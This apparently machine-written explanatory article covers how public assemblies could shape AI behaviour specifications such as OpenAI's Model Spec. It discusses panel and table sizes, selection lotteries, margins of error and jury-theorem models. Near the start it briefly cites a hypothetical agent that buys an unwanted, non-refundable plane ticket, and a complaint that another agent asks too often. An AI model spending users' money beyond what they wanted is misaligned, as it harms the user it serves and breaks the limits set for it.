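# Group size and deliberation time in public assemblies that set AI behaviour norms

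## What public assemblies on AI behaviour decide, and what their designers choose

A public assembly on AI behaviour is a group of ordinary people who study and discuss how an AI model should act, then report their views. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write long documents on that subject, and some have asked members of the public what the documents should contain. An assembly's organisers have to decide how many people to invite, how large the discussion groups should be, and how many hours members should spend on it. Most of the research on these questions concerns other bodies, mainly court juries and assemblies that governments convened on other subjects.

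### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how its AI model should act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its equivalent a constitution and describes it as a crucial part of training, with content that "directly shapes Claude's behavior" (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the document exists so that employees, users, developers and policymakers can debate and decide what the model should do, and that OpenAI then trains and tests its models against it.

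Some of the rules concern AI agents, which take actions for a user as well as answering questions. One question is whether an agent should ask before spending the user's money. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives a hypothetical example in favour of asking, in which a user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The argument against is that an agent that keeps asking does too little on its own. Futurism made this complaint about Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked a web browser and sought confirmation before important steps. The question now applies to ChatGPT's agent, which can make purchases with the user's approval, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026).

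OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the agent and the user first agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the money and time it may spend, and the points at which it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent proposes flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a total budget of $4,000, and asks for confirmation once before it starts booking. OpenAI doesn't require more confirmations because people who face too many may start approving everything automatically.

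Reasonable people can still differ. A person on a tight budget may want a prompt before every payment, while someone who travels each week may want no prompts for purchases below a few thousand dollars. Engineers can measure how often agents buy the wrong thing, but not how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent it. A developer might consult the public on that sort of judgment.

### From public input to text

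The route from public input to a specification has four steps. Someone frames a question, people discuss it, the organisers record a result, and the developer adopts, defers or rejects it.

The framing of the question matters more than it may seem to. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who studied government-commissioned assemblies for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, pass on advice from the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian group that runs assemblies. The foundation advises that a question should state the trade-off, allow several answers and not invite a yes or a no. "Should an agent ask before it buys something?" can be answered yes or no and leaves out the trade-off. A better question would be "When should an agent stop and ask before it spends a user's money, given that each request takes time and that people who get many requests stop reading them?"

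OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the clearest account of the last step. It describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people gave their views on model behaviour. OpenAI turned those views into proposed changes, which staff reviewed internally against safety policy, product plans and risks that the participants had not considered. The company adopted some changes, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on September 12, 2025, about two weeks after the company published the exercise, with several improvements based on the public input.

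OpenAI gives each section of its specification a level of authority, from "root" rules, which no user or outside developer can override, down to guidelines on matters such as tone. In its account of the exercise, OpenAI warned that it would be less likely to adopt public proposals about higher-level sections. The rules on scope and on side effects, including purchases, are root rules, so OpenAI would be least likely to adopt a panel's changes to them, however large the panel's majority.

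The company makes the final decision. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the final text. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic drew on outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy for its constitution. The document still sets out Anthropic's own intentions for Claude.

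In an OECD study of assemblies commissioned by public authorities, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that the vast majority were also advisory. They hold that the authority owes the members a response and its reasons, but not agreement. In the 55 cases where they had data on what followed, authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% and none in 11%. These figures don't justify expecting the same of AI developers, because public authorities answer to voters in a way that companies do not. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI laboratories and national governments, although their concern is the speed of AI development, not the wording of a specification.

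### Assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls

The general name for these bodies is "minipublics". Each is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot or as a representative sample, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their views. Three types recur in the research.

A citizens' assembly meets over several days, often with about 50 to 150 members, and writes joint recommendations. The first was held in British Columbia, Canada, in 2004 and dealt with electoral reform. A citizens' jury, which Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center developed in the United States in 1971, also writes joint recommendations, but with fewer people and in less time. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, usually has several hundred members. They answer the same private questionnaire before and after discussion and write nothing together, so the result is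 a set of opinions and a measure of how much they changed.

Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, calculated averages for each type from the OECD's 2020 data:

| Type | People per panel | Meeting days | First to last meeting | Panels counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | 6 | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | 168 | Joint recommendations |
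| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Under a week | 15 | Opinions and changes in opinion |

These figures describe common practice and are not evidence that 90 people or 18.8 days is the right size or length for an assembly. The figures for assemblies rest on six cases, mostly about constitutions and electoral systems, with between 36 and 161 members. Five other bodies called themselves citizens' assemblies, but Česnulaitytė counted them as juries because their design was closer to a jury's. The database had since grown from 289 cases to more than 600 by 2023, according to People Powered's *OECD deliberative democracy database* (2023).

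An opinion survey differs from all three because respondents answer alone, without discussion, and usually with whatever knowledge they already have. Surveys can reach many people cheaply, but Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that on AI regulation they provide "only broad indicators" of what the public may think of different proposals. OpenAI's 2025 exercise was closer to a survey than to a minipublic. Participants separately ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI listed as a limitation that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and concluded that better methods would need more time for deliberation. With the purchase rule, for example, a person might prefer the cautious answer in every case without ever considering what the fiftieth request for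 approval in a week would be like.

### What "size" and "time" run together

A "bigger" assembly may have more members, more people at each table, or more parallel assemblies in other places. A "longer" one may meet for more hours, or for the same hours spread over more weeks. Designers make at least seven separate choices about size and time, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

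Panel size is the number of people in the whole minipublic, and table size is the number in one discussion group. A panel of 90 might sit at ten tables of nine. If everyone has an equal turn, an hour of table discussion gives each person 6 minutes and 40 seconds, while an hour with all 90 in one conversation gives each person 40 seconds. Organisers can add members without reducing anyone's speaking time as long as they add tables as well.

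Designers also choose how many panels to run in parallel. Germany and Japan have used planning cells, which average 24 people each. Česnulaitytė counted 247 cells in 57 processes, or a little over four cells and roughly 100 people per process. That is about the size of a citizens' assembly, but each member deliberates with no more than a couple of dozen others. Separate panels let organisers check whether a different draw of people reaches the same conclusion. When the panels disagree, someone has to combine their results. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, lists this among the design problems for worldwide discussion of AI.

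Contact hours are the hours each member spends in sessions, while the calendar span is the time from the first session to the last. Citizens' juries that met on consecutive days averaged 3.4 days of meetings, while those that spread their meetings out averaged 4.1 days over a calendar span of seven weeks. Gaps between sessions let members ask for information they lack and organisers find another expert to supply it.

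Those hours are divided among the questions an assembly considers. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered five topics, including abortion and climate change. At six hours a day, a jury of average length has about 25 hours. It could spend all of them on one rule from a specification, but if it considered twenty rules, it would have about an hour and a quarter for each, including the time members need to learn what the rule means.

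The last choice is the decision rule, which turns a panel's views into a result. The same starting opinions can lead to quite different advice for the developer, depending on the rule. Suppose 60 of 100 members want an agent to ask before every purchase and 40 would let it spend freely within a budget. Under a simple majority, the panel recommends asking every time. Under a two-thirds rule it makes no recommendation, and under unanimity it makes none unless the two sides compromise, perhaps on a spending limit that each user sets. If members instead answer a private questionnaire, the developer receives the 60–40 split.

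### Aims that compete

Designers want a panel to represent the public, which is a reason to include more members, but minipublics have had tens or hundreds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools could make larger groups possible and cites a British consultation in which such tools sorted input from more than 100,000 respondents. Sorting helps organisers read the responses, but it does not mean that the respondents have listened to one another.

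Giving each person time to speak requires small tables or long sessions. Preserving minority views, meaning opinions that less than half of the group holds, is harder. The panel must be large enough to include people who hold them, the table assignments must not isolate those people from one another, and the decision rule must not exclude their views from the final result. Many citizens' assemblies attach a minority report to the majority's recommendations for this last reason.

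People need hours of deliberation to form informed opinions. The good-practice principles in the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* set a minimum of four full days in person for a panel writing informed recommendations. The average deliberative poll is much shorter, but its members don't write recommendations. When money is limited, longer deliberation also means fewer members. An organiser who can pay for 2,400 hours of members' time can have 100 people for 24 hours each or 400 people for six.

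A model may also change before an assembly finishes its work. OpenAI usually writes its specification to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, and its release notes record updates to the document in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, from ChatGPT the following February. Minipublics often take longer than three months. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found an average of 6.6 weeks between first and last meetings, and in about half of the cases with known preparation times, the organisers had needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. Together, these periods add up to more than four months, not including the developer's review.

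Advocates of deliberation disagree about how much delay should worry them. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a worldwide in-person process in principle but doubts that there is time for one. *AI governance*, from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, treats some delay as desirable if it makes decisions more legitimate. How much delay matters depends largely on the question. A panel on the quirks of one product could easily report too late to be of use, but the question of how much an agent may spend without asking will outlast several models, so a panel could take four months over it without much loss.

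### How far court juries are a guide

Court juries offer some of the most relevant evidence on the choices above, because they are groups of ordinary people who must talk until they reach a result, and their size and voting rules vary. Courts have ruled on how small a jury may be, and researchers have compared juries of different sizes.

A criminal jury has a different task from an assembly, however. It decides whether the prosecution has proved a charge to a legal standard. The defendant either did the act or did not, so a verdict can be mistaken, and it makes sense to ask whether twelve people err less often than six. Many questions in a behaviour specification have, in OpenAI's words, "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". An error rate for a panel on agent purchases would therefore have no clear meaning, except on factual points such as how often users approve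 a request without reading it. The usual guidance on choosing topics for public deliberation, which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce from the Kettering Foundation, rules out issues that need only a yes or no answer, and a verdict is close to such an answer.

A jury also hears only one case, while a panel may have to divide its hours among dozens of rules. A jury deliberates as one group and its verdict has legal force, whereas a large assembly splits into many tables and gives advice. Jury research is therefore a better guide to what happens within one discussion group, such as who speaks and whether a lone dissenter holds out, than to whether a panel of a given size will reach the right rule for an AI model.

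## How panel size affects which views are present

A larger panel is more likely to include people who hold uncommon views. Basic probability shows how much more likely, assuming that organisers pick members at random from the whole public. In practice they can't, because most people decline, but the calculation shows the most that panel size alone can achieve.

### The chance of one holder, and of two

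Suppose a share p of the public holds a view, and a panel has n randomly chosen members. Each member lacks the view with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one member holds the view is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one person in ten thinks that an AI agent should never spend money, even with the user's approval. A randomly selected group of six has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of including no one with that view, and so a 47% chance of including at least one. *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, submitted to the US Supreme Court by Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, makes the same calculation for a racial minority on a jury. It adds that the calculation applies to any attribute, including social and political attitudes, and counts of real juries show the same pattern.

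One holder of a view may not be enough, since people who disagree with everyone else tend to give way sooner than people with an ally. The chance of exactly one holder is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), because any of the n members could be that person. Subtracting this from the chance of at least one holder gives the chance of at least two.

| Panel size | 10% view: at least one | 10% view: at least two | 2% view: at least one | 2% view: at least two |
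|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 11% | 11% | 1% |
| 12 | 72% | 34% | 22% | 2% |
| 24 | 92% | 71% | 38% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 87% | 60% |

A panel needs 29 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds a view shared by 10% of the public, 59 if 5% share it and 299 if 1% do. It needs 46, 93 and 473 members, respectively, to have the same chance of including at least two. The average citizens' assembly in the OECD's data has 90 members, so it is large enough to include most views held by 5% of the public, but it would miss a view held by 1% about four times in ten.

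A developer that holds panels regularly could reach smaller groups over time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies this for permanent assemblies, which replace their members every six months or every year. Five separate panels of 24 people together have a 91% chance of including at least one person with a view held by 2% of the population. However, that person can only influence the questions their own panel considers, so repeated panels are less useful for a rule that comes up once.

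The formula also assumes that people hold a view before they arrive. Most people do on abortion, but many members will have no settled opinion on how often an AI agent should ask for approval. On a question like this, the panel needs people whose circumstances would lead them to notice a problem, such as someone who manages money for a relative. The same formula applies, but p, now the share of such people in the population, is harder to estimate.

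### From the panel to the table

A view can be present on the panel but isolated at each table. Take 100 people, five of whom hold a view, and seat them at random at ten tables of ten. Once one holder has sat down, 99 seats remain, and 90 of them are at other tables. The chance that all four of the other holders sit elsewhere is

90/99 × 89/98 × 88/97 × 87/96 = 0.68

so a given holder has an ally at the table only about 32% of the time. In about a third of random seatings, all five holders sit at different tables and none of them has an ally.

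Adding people to the panel barely changes a holder's chance of having an ally at the table. If ten of 200 people are holders and the panel sits at twenty tables of ten, the chance is 35%. As long as holders remain 5% of the panel, the chance never exceeds 37%, however large the panel becomes, because each holder still has only nine companions. Seating the panel of 100 at tables of twenty raises the chance to 58%, but gives each person half as long to speak as at a table of ten.

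Organisers could instead seat people who hold the view together. If all five share a table, each has four allies, but the other nine tables never hear the view from someone who holds it. Seating two at one table and three at another would give each of them an ally and bring the view to two tables. Either plan requires organisers to ask members for their opinions in advance.

Reshuffling the tables between sessions is simpler. If each new seating is random, a holder has a 54% chance of having shared a table with an ally after two sessions, 69% after three and 79% after four. The holder still has no ally at the table in about two sessions out of three, and the most important session may be one of those. If organisers also avoid repeat meetings, each member meets nine new people per session, or 36 of the other 99 over four sessions, which raises the chance of having met an ally to 84%.

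It is hard to avoid seating the same people together more than once. Barrett, Gal and colleagues worked on this problem with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits and runs assemblies. Their paper, *Now We're Talking*, points out that even over two sessions, some pairs must meet again if there are more people than the square of the number of tables. With 101 people at ten tables, at least one table has eleven or more members, so at least two of them must share a table in the next session. A panel of 100 at ten tables can avoid this.

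The software the foundation used was designed to maximise the number of pairs who met at least once. For one assembly of 40 people, its four-session plan brought together 164 of 780 possible pairs. Barrett and colleagues' method, which plans one session at a time and chooses each seating to add as much new contact as possible, brought together 320 pairs. Within 20 sessions about 90% of pairs had met. These figures count meetings, and Barrett and colleagues say that how to assign tables to improve the quality of deliberation "remains wide open".

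Organisers usually also want each table to be diverse. The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, which had 104 members at 12 tables, mixed them by political view, age and gender. According to *A New Heuristic Algorithm for Balanced Deliberation Groups* (2024), on one weekend the organisers gave age priority over gender on Saturday and reversed the order on Sunday. Mixing works well for large groups but can isolate members of a small minority. If five people hold a rare view and organisers spread them as evenly as possible over ten tables, each sits with no one who shares it, which is worse than random seating. A better rule for rare views would be to have either no holders or at least two at each table. Organisers could do this with Barrett and colleagues' method, which can already keep chosen people together, for example when members need a translator.

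*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) provides some field evidence on seating people by opinion. It describes a committee of 35 residents who divided cultural grants in Winterthur, Switzerland. Software first sorted them by their earlier online votes into six like-minded tables, then reassigned them to six mixed ones. In each round, every table ranked five projects, and the combined points decided half of the budget. Of the 17 projects that won money this way, seven won mainly because of the like-minded tables and three mainly because of the mixed ones. The mixed tables' choices followed the online vote closely, while the like-minded tables' choices had no significant correlation with it. This suggests that people with unusual tastes did better when they sat together first. More participants found it easy to reach a decision at the like-minded tables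 (83%) than at the mixed ones (65%).

This evidence comes from only one small committee, and the like-minded round always came first, so the order may explain part of the difference. A grant budget can also satisfy several minorities at once, whereas a default rule on purchases applies to every user.

Organisers of online assemblies have less control over who is grouped together, because they don't know who will turn up. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform whose designers first planned to send each participant a link to an assigned room, but dropped the plan as impractical. The software now assigns whoever has arrived to rooms at random. This keeps the rooms similar in size, but chance determines whether a participant has an ally in the room.

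### How precisely a panel measures opinion

If members answer a private questionnaire, the developer learns how common each view is as well as whether it is present. For a percentage near 50%, the 95% margin of error for a random sample of n members is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 0.98/√n. About 95% of random panels of that size would give a figure within that distance of the true one.

| People | Margin of error | If answers at each table of ten correlate at 0.1 |
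|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.5 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.3 points |

Halving a panel's margin of error takes four times as many people. In the OECD's data, the average deliberative poll has 226 members and a margin of ±6.5 points, while the average citizens' jury has 34 members and a margin of about ±17. A jury's vote count is therefore a poor estimate of public opinion, although the reasons its members give may still be valuable.

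The margins in the last column are wider because members influence one another. Before any discussion, people at a random table are no more alike than any other ten members. Afterwards they have heard the same arguments, and one persuasive person may have moved several of them, so their ten answers contain less information than ten independent ones. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the table size and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people at the same table. With tables of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so a panel of 100 gives about as much information as 53 independent people. If every table became unanimous, it would give only as much as ten, with a margin of ±31 points. The 0.1 is illustrative, and organisers can estimate the real value by comparing how much answers vary within tables and between them.

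The wider margin can change whether a result shows majority support. The earlier panel of 100 split 60–40 in favour of an agent asking before every purchase. Treating its members' votes as independent gives an estimate that between 50.4% and 69.6% of the public would want the same, which is a majority even at the low end. With the wider margin, the range is about 47% to 73%, so there may not be a majority.

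Smaller tables reduce the problem. With tables of five and the same correlation, the multiplier falls to 1.4. But an expert who addresses the whole panel can shift views at every table at once. Organisers would have to run separate panels with different speakers to detect this effect, because comparing tables within one panel would not reveal it.

### Volunteers, quotas and people who decline

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how assemblies choose members in two stages. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those willing to serve join a pool. A lottery then selects the panel from that pool. Typically only 2% to 5% of those invited accept, and they differ from those who don't. For example, college graduates are usually overrepresented.

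A larger panel reduces random error but not the error caused by people refusing invitations. The 10% of people who think agents should never spend money might distrust AI companies and accept an invitation from one only 1% of the time, while everyone else accepts 4% of the time. They would then make up 2.7% of the pool, and a random panel of 24 from that pool would include at least one of them 48% of the time, rather than 92%. A panel of 1,000 would put their share at about 2.7%, give or take one point, when their true share is 10%.

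Organisers' main remedy is to set quotas, with a minimum and maximum for each trait that roughly match the population. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. Increasing the panel size can make quotas harder to meet. A pool of 300 volunteers with the proportions above contains about eight people who oppose all agent spending. That is enough to fill a 10% quota on a panel of 40, which requires four, but not on a panel of 100, which requires ten. The organisers of the larger panel would have to send more invitations or persuade reluctant people to come.

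Quotas also make the lottery unequal, since volunteers from scarce groups must have a better chance than the rest. Flanigan and colleagues compared two ways of running the lottery on data from ten real assemblies. The older method, LEGACY, filled seats one at a time while trying to avoid breaking a quota later. In nine of the ten cases it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, typically people with many traits that were common in the pool. Their own method, LEXIMIN, draws a complete panel by lottery, with the odds set to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the largest case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal lottery would have given each a 6.4% chance. The lowest chance was at most 0.03% under LEGACY and 2.6% under LEXIMIN.

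Even a fair lottery among volunteers guarantees representation only for traits that have quotas. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but the wrong number of young women. Organisers could add quotas for combinations of traits, but *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that these soon become too numerous to satisfy. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and four regions make 96 combinations, almost one for every seat on a panel of 100.

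In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) try to improve the representation of traits that have no quotas by choosing with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas. This gives the same result as drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, but their algorithm is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. LEXIMIN chooses among relatively few panels, so some combinations of people are never selected. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as age, their panels were more likely than LEXIMIN's to meet those quotas by chance. However, individuals' chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN.

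Organisers who want a panel to reflect the public's opinions may have to set a quota on the opinions themselves. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool and selected panels from it under different quotas. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's level of concern about climate change no better than simple random samples did, and adding a quota for political party made little difference. A quota on climate concern made the match substantially closer. In the same study, people who chose between hypothetical assembly members cared more about whether a member shared their politics and their concern about the climate than about any demographic trait.

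An assembly on purchases by AI agents could ask volunteers how far they trust software with their money and set quotas based on their answers. It would need a reliable survey of the whole public to set the targets, and few such surveys ask questions this specific. Quotas also can't make the volunteers typical of everyone who shares their view. The few distrustful people who accept an AI company's invitation may be more confident, or less distrustful, than those who ignore it.

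### What theorems about random panels prove

Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, have studied how much worse off the public is when a random panel decides in its place. Their results are more encouraging than the figures on minority views, mainly because they measure this loss rather than whether minority views are present.

*Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) compares referendums with majority votes by a random committee on a series of yes-or-no issues. It counts the issues that go against each person and adds up these counts across the population. A referendum on every issue gives the lowest total. If one random person decides everything, the expected total can be up to twice that minimum. With a committee of three people it is at most 1.316 times the minimum, and with k people at most 1 + 3.639/√k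 times, whatever the number of issues or the size of the population.

That formula gives only an upper limit on the excess, which is 36% for a panel of 100. Direct calculation within the same model gives a worst case of about 4%, when the public splits roughly 54 to 46. A random panel of 100 then backs the less popular side about one time in five. When it does, 54% of people dislike the outcome instead of 46%, which is a relatively small increase. If the public splits 80 to 20, a mistake would leave 80% disliking the outcome instead of 20%, but a panel of that size almost never makes one.

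The result does not measure whether the panel heard a minority. A panel may include nobody who holds a view shared by 5% of the population and still score perfectly if it reaches the same decision as a referendum would. Meir and colleagues state that minority representation is not one of their goals. Their theorem supports a panel of about 100 for a majority vote on clear alternatives, but not for finding objections that most people would overlook.

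One proposal is to give extra votes to panel members whose opinions resemble those of many people outside the panel. When there are only a few unrelated issues, this brings the outcome much closer to the optimum. With many issues, it can leave the cost at least an eighth above the minimum, however large the panel is, because a few members may receive nearly all the votes. A behaviour specification contains many issues, which favours giving each member one vote.

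Specifications rarely reduce to yes-or-no questions, so a model with several options is closer to the task. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) represents people and options as points in a space, where distance stands for dissatisfaction. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. "Distortion" is the whole population's expected total distance from the chosen option, divided by the lowest total that any option could achieve. If everyone has an equal chance of selection, distortion never exceeds 3. To bring it down to 1 + ε with m options, a uniformly random panel needs a size proportional to (1/ε²) × ln(m/ε). This size grows only logarithmically with the number of options and does not depend on the size of the population.

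The constants in the proof are large. With four options, the number that participants ranked in OpenAI's 2025 exercise, the proof requires about 350 people for an excess of 50% and about 10,800 for an excess of 10%. Doubling the options to eight adds fewer than 900 people in the 10% case. Real panels probably need far fewer people than this. Caragiannis and colleagues tested panels of up to 40 people on American and Austrian survey data, and average distortion fell quickly towards 1. But they inferred distances from traits such as education and marital status, not from opinions on a policy.

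Averages can also hide an unlucky draw in which a small faction fills every seat and chooses an option that nearly everyone else dislikes. To prevent this, Caragiannis and colleagues use Fair Greedy Capture, which divides the population into clusters of similar people and picks one person at random from most of them. For panels of three or more, it guarantees that no draw has distortion above 127. This is a weak guarantee, but uniform selection has no limit that holds for all population sizes. In the experiments, the method also beat uniform selection on average. It requires organisers to know everyone's position in advance, which they might for age or region but not for views on AI agents.

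Both of these models assume that the panel finds the best decision for its own members. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption for panels that divide a budget among projects. It shows that if the panel's choice is approximately the best for its members, it is also approximately the best for the public, with a small extra error from sampling. It proves a similar result for fairness, meaning that no group could do better for all its members by taking its share of the money and spending it separately. This is more useful to minorities than a bound on average cost, but it applies to budgets, which can be divided so that 5% of the people get 5% of the money. A rule that an agent must ask before buying cannot be divided like this. The bounds also assume a uniform draw from the whole population, and the paper leaves panels with quotas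 as an open problem, so the bounds are not guarantees for a panel of volunteers.

Although the required panel size does not depend on population, the best size may. Meir and colleagues observe that a mistake affects more people in a larger population, so it is worth paying for more members to avoid one. If each member costs a fixed amount, the best size grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large justifies a panel four times as large. On these grounds, a model with hundreds of millions of users might justify a larger panel than a town's transport plan.

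Theoretical work also gives some support to small discussion groups. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) models many small groups whose discussions feed into a collective choice. Groups of three are enough to bring distortion below 3, the best that any deterministic voting rule can guarantee without discussion, and groups of four are enough to bring it below 2.11, the corresponding limit for rules that use chance. The group size needed to come close to the optimum does not depend on the number of options. The model assumes that each group makes the best possible use of what its members know, which would not hold in a group where one person does most of the talking.

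## Mathematical models of group size, voting rules and error

Theorems about random panels concern how closely a panel's choice matches the public's wishes. An older branch of mathematics deals with how often a group finds the correct answer, assuming there is one. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published its best-known result in 1785, and people still cite it as a reason to prefer large groups.

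### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same probability p of voting for the correct option, that p is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

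Suppose p = 0.6. A majority of five voters is right when three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% with 101. When each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. At 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time with five voters, 25% with 11 and 2% with 101, so a single person would do better than any group. *When to use social information* (King and Cowlishaw, 2007) reached a similar conclusion about animals, which in its model should avoid pooling information that is right less than half the time.

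With more than two options, p can be lower, because voters need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any one of the wrong ones. If 30% of people would choose the correct option out of four and the rest would divide equally among the other three, a very large group would almost always give the correct option the most votes.

Improving each member's judgment can achieve more than adding members. Eleven people who are each right 70% of the time have a 92% chance of reaching a correct majority, about the same as 47 people who are each right 60% of the time. If extra hours of study and discussion raised members' accuracy from 60% to 70%, a panel of 47 could therefore be cut by about three-quarters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that deliberation usually improves judgment, because members learn what the others know, but it can also spread misleading evidence.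 Condorcet's theorem also assumes that a person is equally accurate in a group of three and a group of 333, although some groups are too large for a useful discussion.

### Votes that share a cause

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they have heard the same witness or read the same briefing. Their votes are then correlated, so each additional vote adds less information than an independent one would. Secret ballots don't remove this correlation, because the shared evidence influences people before they vote.

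Suppose a panel's evidence is sound on three-quarters of its questions and misleading on the rest. Each member is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which averages to 60%. But a large panel gets almost all of the misleading questions wrong, so adding members cannot raise its accuracy above 75%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind, which they summarise as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". It requires members' accuracy to be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. The example meets this condition because 70% accuracy is three times as common as 30%.

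### When smaller groups do better

Larger groups can lose their advantage if hard questions mislead people only slightly. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) found in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* that a moderate-sized group is best on average when easy questions are more common than hard ones and members' accuracy is further above one half on the easy questions than below one half on the hard ones.

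For example, members might be right 80% of the time on easy questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones. A group of seven would then be right about 70% of the time overall, and a group of 101 only 61%. Seven people are enough to get nearly all the easy questions right. On the hard ones, where most people are wrong, a large group almost always has a wrong majority, while a small group sometimes happens to have a majority who are right. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, gives five to seven as the likely best size for such decisions.

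This result differs from Dietrich and Spiekermann's because the two assume different mixtures of questions. In the example, members have a 40% chance of being right on many questions and a 60% chance on none, which breaks Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition. Organisers can tell which result applies to their panel only if they know how badly the hard questions mislead people, and they rarely know this in advance.

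Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled group decisions, mainly with animals in mind. Each member follows either a private source of information, with errors independent of other members' errors, or a source that everyone shares. If a fraction q of the group uses private information that is right with probability r, a very large group is always right only when q × r exceeds one half. Otherwise, it is right only as often as the shared source.

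Suppose three-quarters of a panel rely on their own experience, which is right 60% of the time, and the other quarter follow one expert, who is also right 60% of the time. When the expert is wrong, only about 45% of a very large panel (0.75 × 0.6) votes correctly, so the expert effectively decides the vote. Accuracy peaks at 71%, with a panel of 21. The table gives the chance of a correct majority in this example and the three before it.

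| Members | Independent votes | Evidence that sometimes misleads | Easy and hard questions | One shared expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 69% | 70% |
| 21 | 83% | 74% | 67% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 61% | 66% |

The case for small groups is weaker than the title of Kao and Couzin's paper suggests. In their second model, everyone uses a single source whose reliability varies for the whole group at once, and the best size is usually either one person or as many as possible. Also, when the shared source is little better than chance, the best small group is much more accurate than a large one but only slightly more accurate than one person. A more recent model, in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (2026), also has a finite best size when agents take account of each other's decisions.

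Dividing a large panel into tables can recover some of the small group's advantage. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* shows that subgroups reduce a group's effective size, which can help when everyone shares a source. If 99 people sit at 11 tables of nine, each table votes, and the majority of tables decides, accuracy rises from 66% to 68% in the shared-expert example. With independent votes, it falls from 98% to 95%. These differences are too small to justify discarding the individual votes, so finding a second expert would make more sense.

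### Size and decision rule together

All the figures so far assume a simple majority. Under a stricter rule, the group may also fail to reach a decision, which in a court is called a hung jury.

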